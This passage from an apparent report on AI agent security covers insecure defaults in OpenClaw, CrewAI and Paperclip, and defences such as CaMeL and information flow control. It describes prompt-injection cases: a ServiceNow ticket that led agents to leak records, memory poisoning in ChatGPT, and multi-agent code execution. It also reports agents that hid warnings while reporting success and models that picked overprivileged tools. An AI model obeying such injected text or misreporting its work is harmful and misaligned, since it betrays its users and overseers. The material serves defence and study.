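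Keeping the gateway local does not remove the risk either. One of the flaws fixed in January let an attacker take control of a local-only gateway if its owner clicked a malicious link.

### Whether callers must authenticate

Before the project was renamed OpenClaw, an owner could run the gateway with no authentication. Cruz notes that the first release under the new name removed this option. The February code review found that the gateway would not start with non-local connections enabled unless the owner had set a password or token, and that local connections needed neither because the designers trusted the machine.

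OpenClaw has since tightened the local default. By October 2026 its documentation described authentication as required by default, and its set-up program as generating a token even for local use. The gateway rejects blank passwords and the placeholder values printed in the project's examples. A separate security audit warns about passwords and tokens shorter than 24 characters, but the owner has to run it, so a weak password may still go unnoticed. The documentation also mentions an unauthenticated mode for private connections, which suggests the old option has returned in a narrower form.

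Trusting local connections caused problems because remote requests can look local. Some owners placed another web server in front of the gateway to pass on requests from the internet. These requests appeared to come from the gateway's own machine, and Cruz reports that this could leave an installation fully exposed with no authentication. Current versions reject such requests unless the owner has registered the other server. A GitLab advisory describes a similar flaw in a component that OpenClaw started when an owner turned on its sandboxed browser. The component accepted only local connections, but it let any caller control the browser without a password or token.

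The same assumption failed in Paperclip, an open-source platform for running teams of agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, reports that Paperclip's local development mode treated every request as coming from an administrator. But the developer's web browser runs on the same machine and loads pages written by strangers. Researchers at Oasis Security showed that a malicious page could use the browser to send requests that Paperclip would carry out.

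Paperclip's other mode required users to log in, but anyone could register without confirming an email address. New users could also approve their own requests for a powerful access key. Separation of privilege would have required someone else's approval. The platform checked for administrator rights when a user created a company directly but not when the user imported one. Complete mediation requires the same check on both routes. Together, these faults let a stranger run commands on the server, a vulnerability that received the maximum severity score of 10. Paperclip's developers fixed all the reported flaws.

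OpenClaw makes connections convenient in a safer way. By default, its gateway automatically admits certain new machines on a private network. According to OpenClaw, being on the network is not enough by itself, and the gateway admits a machine only after logging in to it over SSH and confirming that it holds the exact key named in the request. An owner who wants to approve every machine by hand has to turn this feature off.

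### Running commands without approval

After a caller reaches the agent and passes any login, the next safeguard is a check on what the agent does. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, from the version 2026.5.7 documentation, describes two settings for shell commands on the owner's machine. One determines whether OpenClaw may run no commands, only those on an approved list, or all of them. The other determines whether it asks a person never, only for commands missing from the list, or every time. By default, OpenClaw allows all commands and never asks, a combination the project calls "YOLO mode".

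OpenClaw adopted this default in version 2026.4.2, released in early April 2026, according to its release notes. The earlier default is less certain. The February code review states that tools needed human confirmation by default, but it cites no code for this claim, although it does for its findings about the network.

OpenClaw calls the default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself", because the project supports gateways used by one trusted operator or by a team whose members trust one another. It advises anyone with hostile users to give them separate gateways. Because it assumes this trust, it also lets agents on one gateway read and message one another's sessions by default. On this view, approval prompts are meant to protect operators from accidents, not to separate one user from another, and an operator who could type the command personally gains little from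 having to confirm it.

OpenClaw applies fail-safe defaults to the people who contact the agent. According to OpenClaw, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." So on most chat services, an unknown sender receives a pairing code instead of an answer, and the agent responds only in groups that the owner has approved. Psychological acceptability is also a practical reason not to ask the owner about every command, because an owner who has to approve dozens of harmless commands a day may stop reading them.

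For shell commands, however, OpenClaw reverses the principle and allows everything until someone writes a rule against it. Suppose the invoice assistant runs on OpenClaw with this default. It needs only one small program to read PDF files, but it can run any command. Nobody would notice the extra permission, because the invoices would still get paid. If OpenClaw asked for approval by default, the bookkeeper would see a prompt the first time the assistant opened a PDF and could approve that program alone.

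Another weakness in the trusted-operator argument is that the model writes the commands, not the operator, and OpenClaw tells operators to assume that the model can be manipulated. Pairing codes identify who sends a chat message, but not who wrote an email or web page that the agent reads while carrying out the request. If an invoice contains an injected instruction, the resulting command runs with the bookkeeper's authority, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. The default may do little harm on a spare machine that holds nothing valuable, but the trust between owner and software does not justify it for an assistant that reads strangers' messages on its owner's main computer.

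OpenClaw's default, YOLO mode, can weaken other safeguards too. OpenClaw can run the model through Anthropic's Claude command-line program, which has its own permission prompts. In YOLO mode, OpenClaw starts that program with the prompts turned off unless the owner specifies otherwise. It also skips its own check for commands written to disguise what they do.

Owners can choose to require approvals, and OpenClaw's are fairly careful. It stores the approval policy both in its main settings and in a separate file on the machine that runs the commands, and applies whichever is stricter. Each approval covers the exact command and working directory. Where OpenClaw can identify the script a command will run, it blocks the command if the script changes after approval. This guards against the outdated approvals that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. The project acknowledges that OpenClaw cannot trace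 every file a command might load.

Later versions offer more choices between asking every time and never asking. A July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's documentation describes an automatic mode that runs commands on the approved list at once and has an automated reviewer examine the rest before involving a person. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* lists four levels of access for each session, from read-only to full, and only an administrator can choose full access. However, sessions that began without one of these levels keep their earlier permissions, so upgrading alone does not tighten permissions in an existing installation.

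### When a safeguard is unavailable

CrewAI, a library for building teams of agents, offered a tool that ran Python code inside a Docker container. If the tool could not reach Docker, it used a weaker sandbox instead, so developers could lose a safeguard they had chosen. The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (March 2026) warned that code could escape from this sandbox. Anyone able to influence the agent, including through prompt injection, could then run commands on the machine.

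Developers had to add the tool or turn on code execution themselves, so a new CrewAI agent did not have this problem. The insecure default was that the tool kept running code when Docker failed. Someone could test an agent with Docker running, deploy it, and have no reason to notice when Docker stopped, because the agent would keep working. An agent that failed closed would have stopped running code, and someone would have investigated.

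CrewAI's first reply partly defended the design. It pointed out that its documentation described the fallback and said that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. It also disputed the CERT Coordination Center's finding that CrewAI did not properly check whether Docker was still running, saying that the tool checked before each piece of code. Even by CrewAI's account, if the check failed, the tool ran the code with weaker protection instead of refusing to run it. The company accepted that users might not expect this and said it was considering clearer warnings and an option to fail closed.

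In a statement dated 20 May 2026, CrewAI reported that it had since removed the tool entirely, along with the weaker sandbox, and it directed users to external sandboxes. It had also fixed two other flaws by adding checks on file paths and web addresses to more than twenty tools. Owners can turn off the file-path checks, but only by changing a setting whose name includes the words "allow unsafe".

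OpenClaw must also either refuse or allow a command when it needs approval and nobody is available to give it. A January 2026 copy of OpenClaw's documentation lists refusal as the default. The documentation for version 2026.5.7 does too, but it also lists permission as part of the default YOLO mode. Which default applies seldom matters while OpenClaw never asks for approval, but it can matter once an owner has turned on another rule that requires it. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-42423* (2026) describes one such case. Before version 2026.4.8, some commands containing program code could run after an approval request timed out, even if the owner had required explicit approval for them. The record classifies this as failing open and lists no known exploitation as of 30 April.

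In version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw began blocking the installation of skills and plugins when its security scan could not finish. Within days, it released the version that allowed all commands by default. That change loosened control over commands, even though a deceived model with access to a shell can do much the same damage as a malicious add-on.

### Listing what is forbidden or what is permitted

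CrewAI's weaker sandbox had relied on a denylist, which blocks the items it names and allows everything else. The list named Python modules, which are packages of ready-made code, that could help a program escape, but it omitted one such module. CrewAI first planned to add that module and some related ones, which would have closed the known gap but left any others open. An allowlist instead blocks everything it does not name.

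OpenClaw replaced a denylist with an allowlist in April 2026, after a similar failure. Its agents can use a tool that changes the gateway's own settings, which lets an owner adjust the assistant by chatting with it. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), developers maintained the denylist of sensitive settings by hand, and it fell behind as they added new settings. A model under an attacker's influence could then change how the gateway ran commands, connected to the network or forwarded credentials. The changes survived a restart, so the damage could outlast the conversation.

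Only the owner's agent could use the tool, but the project still rated the flaw as high severity because the language model is untrusted under its security model. By default, however, the same model can run shell commands without anyone's approval, which is hard to reconcile with that reasoning. An agent that can run any command on the gateway's machine may be able to edit the settings file without using the protected tool.

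Since version 2026.4.23, an agent can use the tool to change only a short list of settings, such as those for its prompts and model and those that decide when it answers in a group chat. The gateway rejects changes to any other setting, including settings added later. If developers forget to list a setting, the gateway now blocks changes to it instead of leaving a security hole. In August, the project added the default model to the list and made the gateway give reasons for its rejections, recording both changes as a bug fix.

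## Why do agents give every source the same trust?

When a model sends a request to change one of OpenClaw's settings, the gateway can check which setting it is, but not whose words led to the request. The owner may have asked for the change in the chat, or the instruction may have come from a web page. The model receives the owner's messages and the web page's text in one prompt, along with any skills and memories. A framework can add a note about where each piece came from, but the model processes the note as more text, and nothing forces it to treat the pieces differently.

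### Instructions and data inside one agent

Other parts of a computer do keep instructions and data apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and elsewhere, gives two examples. An operating system can mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so the processor will not run code that an intruder writes to memory. Database programmers prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which fix a command's structure and leave placeholders for the user's input. An intruder can sometimes get around memory protection by misusing code that is already present, but the protection does not depend on recognising hostile data.

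Language models have no equivalent, so developers try to approximate one. Some put delimiters, or special markers, around outside text, or repeat the user's request after it. Others train the model on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions from the developer and the user above anything that arrives through a tool. These methods make attacks succeed less often, but they cannot guarantee separation, because the model has learned from examples how to treat a marker, and an attacker can keep trying wordings that the examples did not cover. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a large public contest in which attackers had at least some success against every leading model.

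Even an agent that obeyed the markers perfectly would have a problem, because a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds. It may need to learn how to use a service from the service's documentation, and a skill consists of instructions that somebody else wrote. Web pages similarly load scripts from other sites while they run, but the browser knows the address each script came from, and the site's owner can list the addresses that scripts may load from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent framework has much poorer information about where an instruction came from, and that nobody has decided in advance which sources the task will require.

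Memory can make text from an untrusted source look even more trustworthy. The position paper describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, which saved facts about its user for later conversations. A web page or document could plant instructions in these memories that made the app send the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. Because the app treated its memories as a record of the user's own preferences, the planted text gained the user's authority.

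### Trust between agents

Text can gain authority in the same way when one agent passes it to another. ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets and other internal company work, and its Now Assist agents can hand tasks to one another. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni described how its researcher Aaron Costello had used this feature to read a ticket that should have been inaccessible.

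Three defaults made this possible. The language models that ServiceNow offered for these agents supported agent discovery, agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and the platform marked each published agent as discoverable. If an agent could not finish a task alone, a background component searched its team for one that could help. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators did not know this component existed.

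Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then used an ordinary account, which could submit tickets but not read other people's, to submit a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records outside the company.

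ServiceNow's access rules were working during the test. But Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation unless a company configures them otherwise, so the rules limited the agents to what the administrator could do, not what the ticket's writer could do. The agents were confused deputies, like Tymshare's compiler. Limiting the categorising agent's own tools did not help much either, because it could request the use of another agent's tools.

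AppOmni reports that ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour was intended and revised its documentation to explain it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the two companies seem to agree about how the software behaves. They differ on who should have to act. AppOmni advises customers to divide agents into teams by task and to require a person's approval for powerful actions. Customers can do this only once they know the platform has grouped the agents, so the grouping is an insecure default even if it is deliberate.

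OpenClaw also connects agents by default, because it is designed for gateways whose users all trust one another, a rule it calls "one trust boundary per gateway". Within that boundary, OpenClaw sets session visibility to "all" and turns on messaging between agents. Any agent outside a sandbox can therefore list, read, search and message every other agent's sessions, including those that contain other users' conversations. A sandboxed session can normally reach only itself and the sessions it started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcript. A session's identifier only routes messages and does not prove that the sender is authorized to access the session.

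OpenClaw does not count these defaults as a vulnerability. It also closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is consistent with the rule, but the rule concerns which people may share a gateway, and agents read text from many other people. Suppose the invoice company's owner runs a payroll agent on the same gateway as the invoice assistant. This satisfies the rule because there is only one operator. But a stranger can email the invoice assistant, which by default can read the payroll agent's conversations. OpenClaw advises narrowing visibility when agents on one gateway deserve different levels of trust, and owners can choose which pairs of agents may communicate, but as with Now Assist, someone has to set up the separation.

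*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how often trust between agents let outside content take control. The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for teams of agents, CrewAI, AutoGen and MetaGPT, using four OpenAI and Google models from 2024. In the main experiment, a user asked the team to open a web page containing hostile content, and the researchers recorded whether the team then ran the attacker's code. They ran each combination of framework, model and wording ten times.

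Averaged across models, the code ran in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on how the team was organised, though the paper's separate figures for each model suggest somewhat higher averages for AutoGen. Results for individual models ranged from 2% to 100%. Older prompt injections, designed to mislead a single agent, worked at most 1% of the time in the same systems. The OpenAI models usually refused when a user asked them directly to run such code. In several trials, one agent recognised the code as malicious or declined to write it, but the team ran harmful code anyway. Sometimes the agent that noticed the danger reported success to the coordinating agent without passing on its warning.

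The rates are a poor guide to current products because the models are two years old, but the weakness in the design does not depend on the model. A coordinating agent trusts another agent's report as an account of that agent's own work, even though most of the text may have come from a web page.

### Identifying agents and labelling data

Agents could prove their identities to one another, such as by signing each message with a secret key. This would stop an impostor from posing as the ledger agent, but it would not have stopped Costello's test, in which a genuine Now Assist agent made a real request to another genuine agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication shows where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct. A signature from a known software maker might justify relaxing the restrictions on that maker's documentation, but a policy would still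 have to specify this.

A framework has to label data and keep the labels attached if it is to track an untrusted source's words after a trusted agent repeats them. This is called information flow control, and the ADEPT system used a simple form of it for classified files. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, connects recent work on agents to theory from 1976.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains data labels with two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A piece of data can carry neither mark, either one or both, so there are four possible labels. Anything computed from two pieces of data carries the union of their labels. If x has the label {U} and y has the label {S}, a summary of both has the label {U, S}. Each tool has a rule for which marks it accepts. A payment tool might refuse an account number marked U, because an outsider could have chosen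 it, and a tool that emails outsiders might refuse any text marked S. The framework makes these checks in ordinary code, so they don't depend on how persuasive the text was to the model.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines such labels with a division of work between two models. It builds on a design that Willison had proposed two years earlier (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In that design, a privileged model plans the task and can call tools but never reads outside content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An injected sentence therefore could not change the plan, but it could still make the quarantined model return a false value, such as an attacker's email address, which the plan would then use.

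CaMeL's answer is to have the privileged model write the plan as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. For the bookkeeper's request to draft payments for the week's invoices, the program might look like this:

```
invoices = search_mailbox("invoices received this week")
for invoice in invoices:
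    details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the supplier and amount", invoice)
    supplier = look_up_ledger(details.supplier)
    draft_payment(supplier.account, details.amount)
```

The privileged model writes these lines from the bookkeeper's request and descriptions of the tools, before anyone opens an email. The interpreter then runs the search and gives each invoice to the quarantined model, which returns a supplier's name and an amount. If an invoice contains an instruction to search for confidential letters, it may influence the quarantined model. But the program has no step that searches for letters and the quarantined model cannot add one, so the worst it can do is return a wrong name or amount.

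The interpreter also labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label: sources, which record where a value came from, and readers, which record who may see it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's tokens, they describe data and do not by themselves grant access. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. The company could require the account number for a payment to come from the ledger. A forged invoice with a changed account number would then have no effect, because the program takes the number from the ledger.

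The policy is hard to write because both the recipient and the amount depend on the email. The account number is stored in the ledger, but the program used the email to decide which entry to look up, so a forged invoice could still direct a payment to the wrong supplier. The amount comes straight from the email. A policy that refused every value influenced by an email would block all four of the week's payments, including the genuine ones. The company could instead accept any supplier in the ledger up to a fixed amount, but this would let through a modestly inflated invoice. Or it could have the bookkeeper confirm each payment, which helps only if the bookkeeper reads each request carefully, and Willison shares the concern that frequent prompts discourage this.

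CaMeL has two other gaps. It treats tool descriptions as trusted, so if the company put the text of its third-party PDF skill into the privileged model's prompt, the skill's author could influence the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues also note that each policy examines one tool call at a time, so it cannot easily express a rule about the whole task, such as a requirement to close every ticket the agent opens. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program against such rules before it runs. In a security-team scenario, it caught all seven of their unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen most of the seven to fall outside CaMeL's policies, so the result shows what kind of rule CaMeL lacks but doesn't measure how often such a rule is needed.

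### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with prompt injections that testers can switch on or off. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites the developers' report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an ordinary agent's.

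Other researchers have found that CaMeL reduces task completion much more. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97. Both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked another 17, although none of the tasks contained an attack.

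Garby and colleagues separated the effect of the plan from the effect of the policies by running CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. CaMeL succeeded in 66.7% of runs with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a second model showed a similar drop. The policies did add security, since a few attacks succeeded with them off and none succeeded in the runs that finished with them on.

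They also counted how many attacks each part should be expected to stop. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would not include. Fixing the plan in advance will usually defeat these attacks, however the data is labelled. In the other 47, the plan already contained a call that the attacker could misuse, such as a payment, and only a check on the data could help. An owner who turned off the policies to get more work done would therefore keep much of the protection, but would lose it mostly in tasks where the agent handles money or messages.

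The studies' results probably differ because they used different models and adapted the software in different ways, and because a strict policy blocks more harmless work than a lenient one. The developers' 77% shows what CaMeL can achieve in a favourable set-up, but a company can't use it to predict how well CaMeL will work with policies it writes itself.

CaMeL's labels can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter sometimes lost a label when a value depended on a condition in the program. They built an alternative with its own small programming language and a computer-checked proof that its labels follow the data correctly. Their agent completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies throughout.

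### When CaMeL agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a group of agents can be insecure even when every agent in it runs CaMeL. In their experiment, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database could not change the coordinator's plan, because the coordinator's privileged model never read the data. But the coordinator's program put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model then read the planted instruction and wrote a plan that also sent the applicants' information to an outsider.

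The researchers prove that this problem is general. If one agent can put a tool's result into its instructions to another, outside text can shape the second agent's plan, even if each agent follows its own plan perfectly. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data with its labels attached. The interpreter blocks anything that depends on a tool's output from the instruction channel, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read the data channel. Under multi-CaMeL, Costello's ticket could have reached the second Now Assist agent only as data.

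To test the remedy, they divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and made 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent did so by crossing from one agent to another. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without protection. The researchers attribute this partly to the benchmark's choice of attacks and do not take it as proof of immunity.

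The table shows the share of harmless tasks that each model completed. The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out 52 tasks that it refused, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a test of prompt injection.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
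| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without security policies, so the losses come from planning in advance and from the restrictions on communication. Most failures occurred because the agent needed an extra step that became apparent only after it had read something. The invoice assistant would have this problem if a supplier emailed to say that the real invoice was on a website. Stronger models write plans that allow for more possibilities, which may be why they lose less. But on a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, ordinary CaMeL reduced Fable 5's success from 88.4% to 67.0%, a much larger loss than GPT-5.5's.

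Multi-CaMeL also assumes that agents form a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from only one other. OpenClaw's agents have no such hierarchy by default, and they can message one another freely and read one another's transcripts. The researchers leave that case for later work.

### When everything carries every label

Labels work well while a program moves values around, because the interpreter can follow each one, but they work less well inside a language model. If the quarantined model reads four invoices and writes one summary, nobody can say for certain which invoice influenced which sentence. It is safest to assume that every invoice influenced every sentence, so the summary has to carry all four labels. If the assistant saves the summary to memory and consults it the next day, that day's work inherits the labels too. After a while nearly everything carries nearly every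 label, and a policy has to either block most of the agent's work or ignore the labels. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion.

This can stop agents from completing many harmless tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the information flow policy of FIDES, another system that labels agents' data, on AgentDojo. The agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks with that policy, 62.5% with a different policy based on where data came from, and 83.7% with only a simple defence that repeats the user's request.

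Arranging agents differently can slow the spread of sensitivity labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of teams of agents carrying out tasks of up to twenty tool calls. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and every agent kept any label it received. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because a message sent through an intermediary gives its label to the intermediary too. When four of twenty calls introduced a label, the share of calls involving sensitive data was about five percentage points higher in a team that sent everything through one coordinator than in a team with direct links.

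Using more agents also helped, because each handled less of the data, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. But in the layouts that benefited most, the number of links to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. No layout stopped the spread altogether. The simulation used no language model and allowed no exceptions to the labelling rule, so its results apply to the strictest form of information flow control, not to every product.

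A more precise method would remove labels from inputs the model did not use. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs a model used by examining its attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes to the next word. A model can attend to something without using it, so the tool learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate real use. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that affected the output, it cleared between 43.9% and 65.6% of those that did not. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the surplus labels and let no attack through.

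That leaves most of the problem in place. In the open-source programs that Xu and colleagues studied, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output. Even a perfect tool would have kept the labels on the rest, because they did affect the output. The 1% figure also holds only on average, and only if new inputs resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and an attacker has good reason to make inputs that don't.

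Information flow control has always needed exceptions for this reason. Declassification lets chosen secret data out, and endorsement lets a program treat chosen untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The bookkeeper endorses an invoice's amount by approving the payment. Kim and colleagues think agents will need safe, automatic rules for such decisions to make labels practical. In Garby and colleagues' system, the model can write endorsements into its program, but only before it reads any outside data. When they removed this ability, success on the banking tasks fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

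With endorsement, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could not do the task without endorsing the file. The file's label correctly marked the text as untrusted, but could not show whether the bill was genuine.

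## Can an agent's permissions be cut down to its task?

A limit on how much the agent could pay, and to whom, would have reduced the loss from that forged bill. The principle of least privilege applies such limits to every permission a component holds. But agents often hold many more permissions than their tasks need, and the excess is hard to remove.

### How agents come to hold too much

Some excess permissions come with the skills and plugins the owner installs. A skill's programs usually run with all of the agent's permissions, whatever the skill is for, and a plugin has the framework's permissions. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), who propose an operating system for agents in *AgentKernel*, point out that a malicious script in a skill is dangerous even when the model behaves well. The script is ordinary code on the owner's machine, so it can use the agent's files and credentials without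 deceiving the model.

Shared credentials can also give an agent more access than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through MCP. If the user logs in with a classic GitHub access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. In 2025, security researchers reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could make such an agent publish its user's private code, using a token that was valid for every step. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

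Permissions also outlast the reasons for granting them. In the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK partners, the owners of the hypothetical procurement agent gave it broad access to avoid friction and never reviewed that access. The attacker who compromised a minor tool could therefore use the agent as a confused deputy. If the tool had held only the permissions its job required, the attacker would have gained little. A later review might also have caught the problem, but nothing prompted one while the agent was doing its work.

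In another of the guidance's hypothetical cases, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to a support agent and gives the component broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Complete mediation would have required a new check for each request.

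People and ordinary software also hold more permissions than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. An agent might try a permission that its task does not call for, whereas an employee may never do so. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models tasks with six tools each, three of which had greater permissions than the other three. Human reviewers had discarded any task that the less powerful tools could not complete. According to Parkinson and colleagues, six of the eleven models still chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of the 544 scenarios.

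### Twenty grants for a task that needs three

The invoice assistant has four components and five relevant permissions, so if all the components share the agent's authority, there are 4 × 5 = 20 grants. The table shows which of them the bookkeeper's weekly request requires. "Open network connections" means connections to any internet address, since the framework maintains the links to the mailbox, the ledger and the bank.

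| Component | Read mail | Read ledger | Draft payment | Send payment | Open network connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Needed | Excess | Excess | Excess | Excess |
| Ledger lookup | Excess | Needed | Excess | Excess | Excess |
| Payment drafter | Excess | Excess | Needed | Excess | Excess |
| PDF skill | Excess | Excess | Excess | Excess | Excess |

No component needs the "send payment" permission, because the bookkeeper sends the payments. The PDF skill needs none of the permissions in the table, because the framework can pass it one attachment and receive the text.

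The 17 excess grants don't help the bookkeeper, but an attacker could use any of them. A malicious PDF skill with all five permissions could read the company's letters and send them to a stranger. If the skill had no permissions, the worst it could do is return false text. That could still put a wrong amount into a draft, so the bookkeeper has to compare the draft with the invoice.

Even the three remaining grants are broad. "Draft payment", for example, covers any amount to any account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments the call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to a sub-agent. For the invoice assistant, a rule about arguments could restrict drafts to suppliers in the ledger, and a rule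 about data could make the ledger lookup return only the supplier's account number. Each added rule further limits what an attacker can do, but someone has to write it correctly.

### Why a phone app is easier

Android solved a simpler version of this problem by having each app's developer choose from a set list of permissions, which the user sees when installing the app. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this works because an app generally does a fixed set of jobs that its developer knows in advance. An agent's developer doesn't know its jobs in advance, because the user describes them in ordinary language and may ask for a different one an hour later.

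On Tuesday, for example, the bookkeeper might ask the invoice assistant to email a supplier about a missing invoice, which requires a permission the table does not list. If the company grants it permanently, the assistant can also send email on days when it only drafts payments, and an attacker could exploit that by hiding an instruction in an invoice. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma: a policy that permits every task is too broad to stop attacks, but one written for a single task is too narrow for the next.

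The necessary permissions can also change during a task. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in a particular email. Nobody can list the required tools in advance, because they depend on what the email says. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent legitimately needs more access. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and it reaches the agent as text returned by a tool, just as the legitimate request did.

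Vetting a skill once is not enough either. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites research showing that whether a skill oversteps depends on the task it is serving, so an action that is necessary for one request may be excessive for another. A company can find out by experiment which permissions a repeated task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) checks the permissions called for by a software project's instructions to coding agents. It runs the task with all of them, then again with one removed, to see whether the agent needed it. When two permissions overlap, this test can make each look unnecessary because the agent still has the other.

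For new tasks, a person or a program has to turn the user's words into rules that software can enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem. A mathematical proof can show that a system enforces its rules, but not that the rules match what the user meant.

Clearer instructions help keep an agent within its task. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reran 128 tasks on three coding products with explicit rules about what the user had authorised. None of the products proposed an action outside those rules in the 384 runs, so some overreach seems to come from vague requests. But a deceived model may ignore such rules, so something outside the model still has to enforce them.

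### Fixed scopes

The simplest approach is to give each agent a fixed set of permissions based on its role. A GitHub token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the theft of private code. But if the user next asks the agent to fix a failing build, it needs write access, and the request after that may involve another repository. The user can issue a new token each time or issue one broad token, which is easier.

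Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much access an agent keeps when its permissions depend only on a fixed role. The test used 600 requests from an invented company with six departments and fifteen possible permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small language model that read each request and predicted which permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

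The second figure includes permissions that the model should have left in place. On 100 requests reserved for testing, the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of cases and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld too much in 11% and granted too much in 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold too much in fewer than 10% of cases and have an average precision of at least 90%, and neither model met both conditions at any setting. An attacker who can influence the task description can also make the predictor grant too much. The results show that a role is a poor guide to what a particular task needs, but the predictor is not yet accurate enough to run without a person to handle its mistakes.

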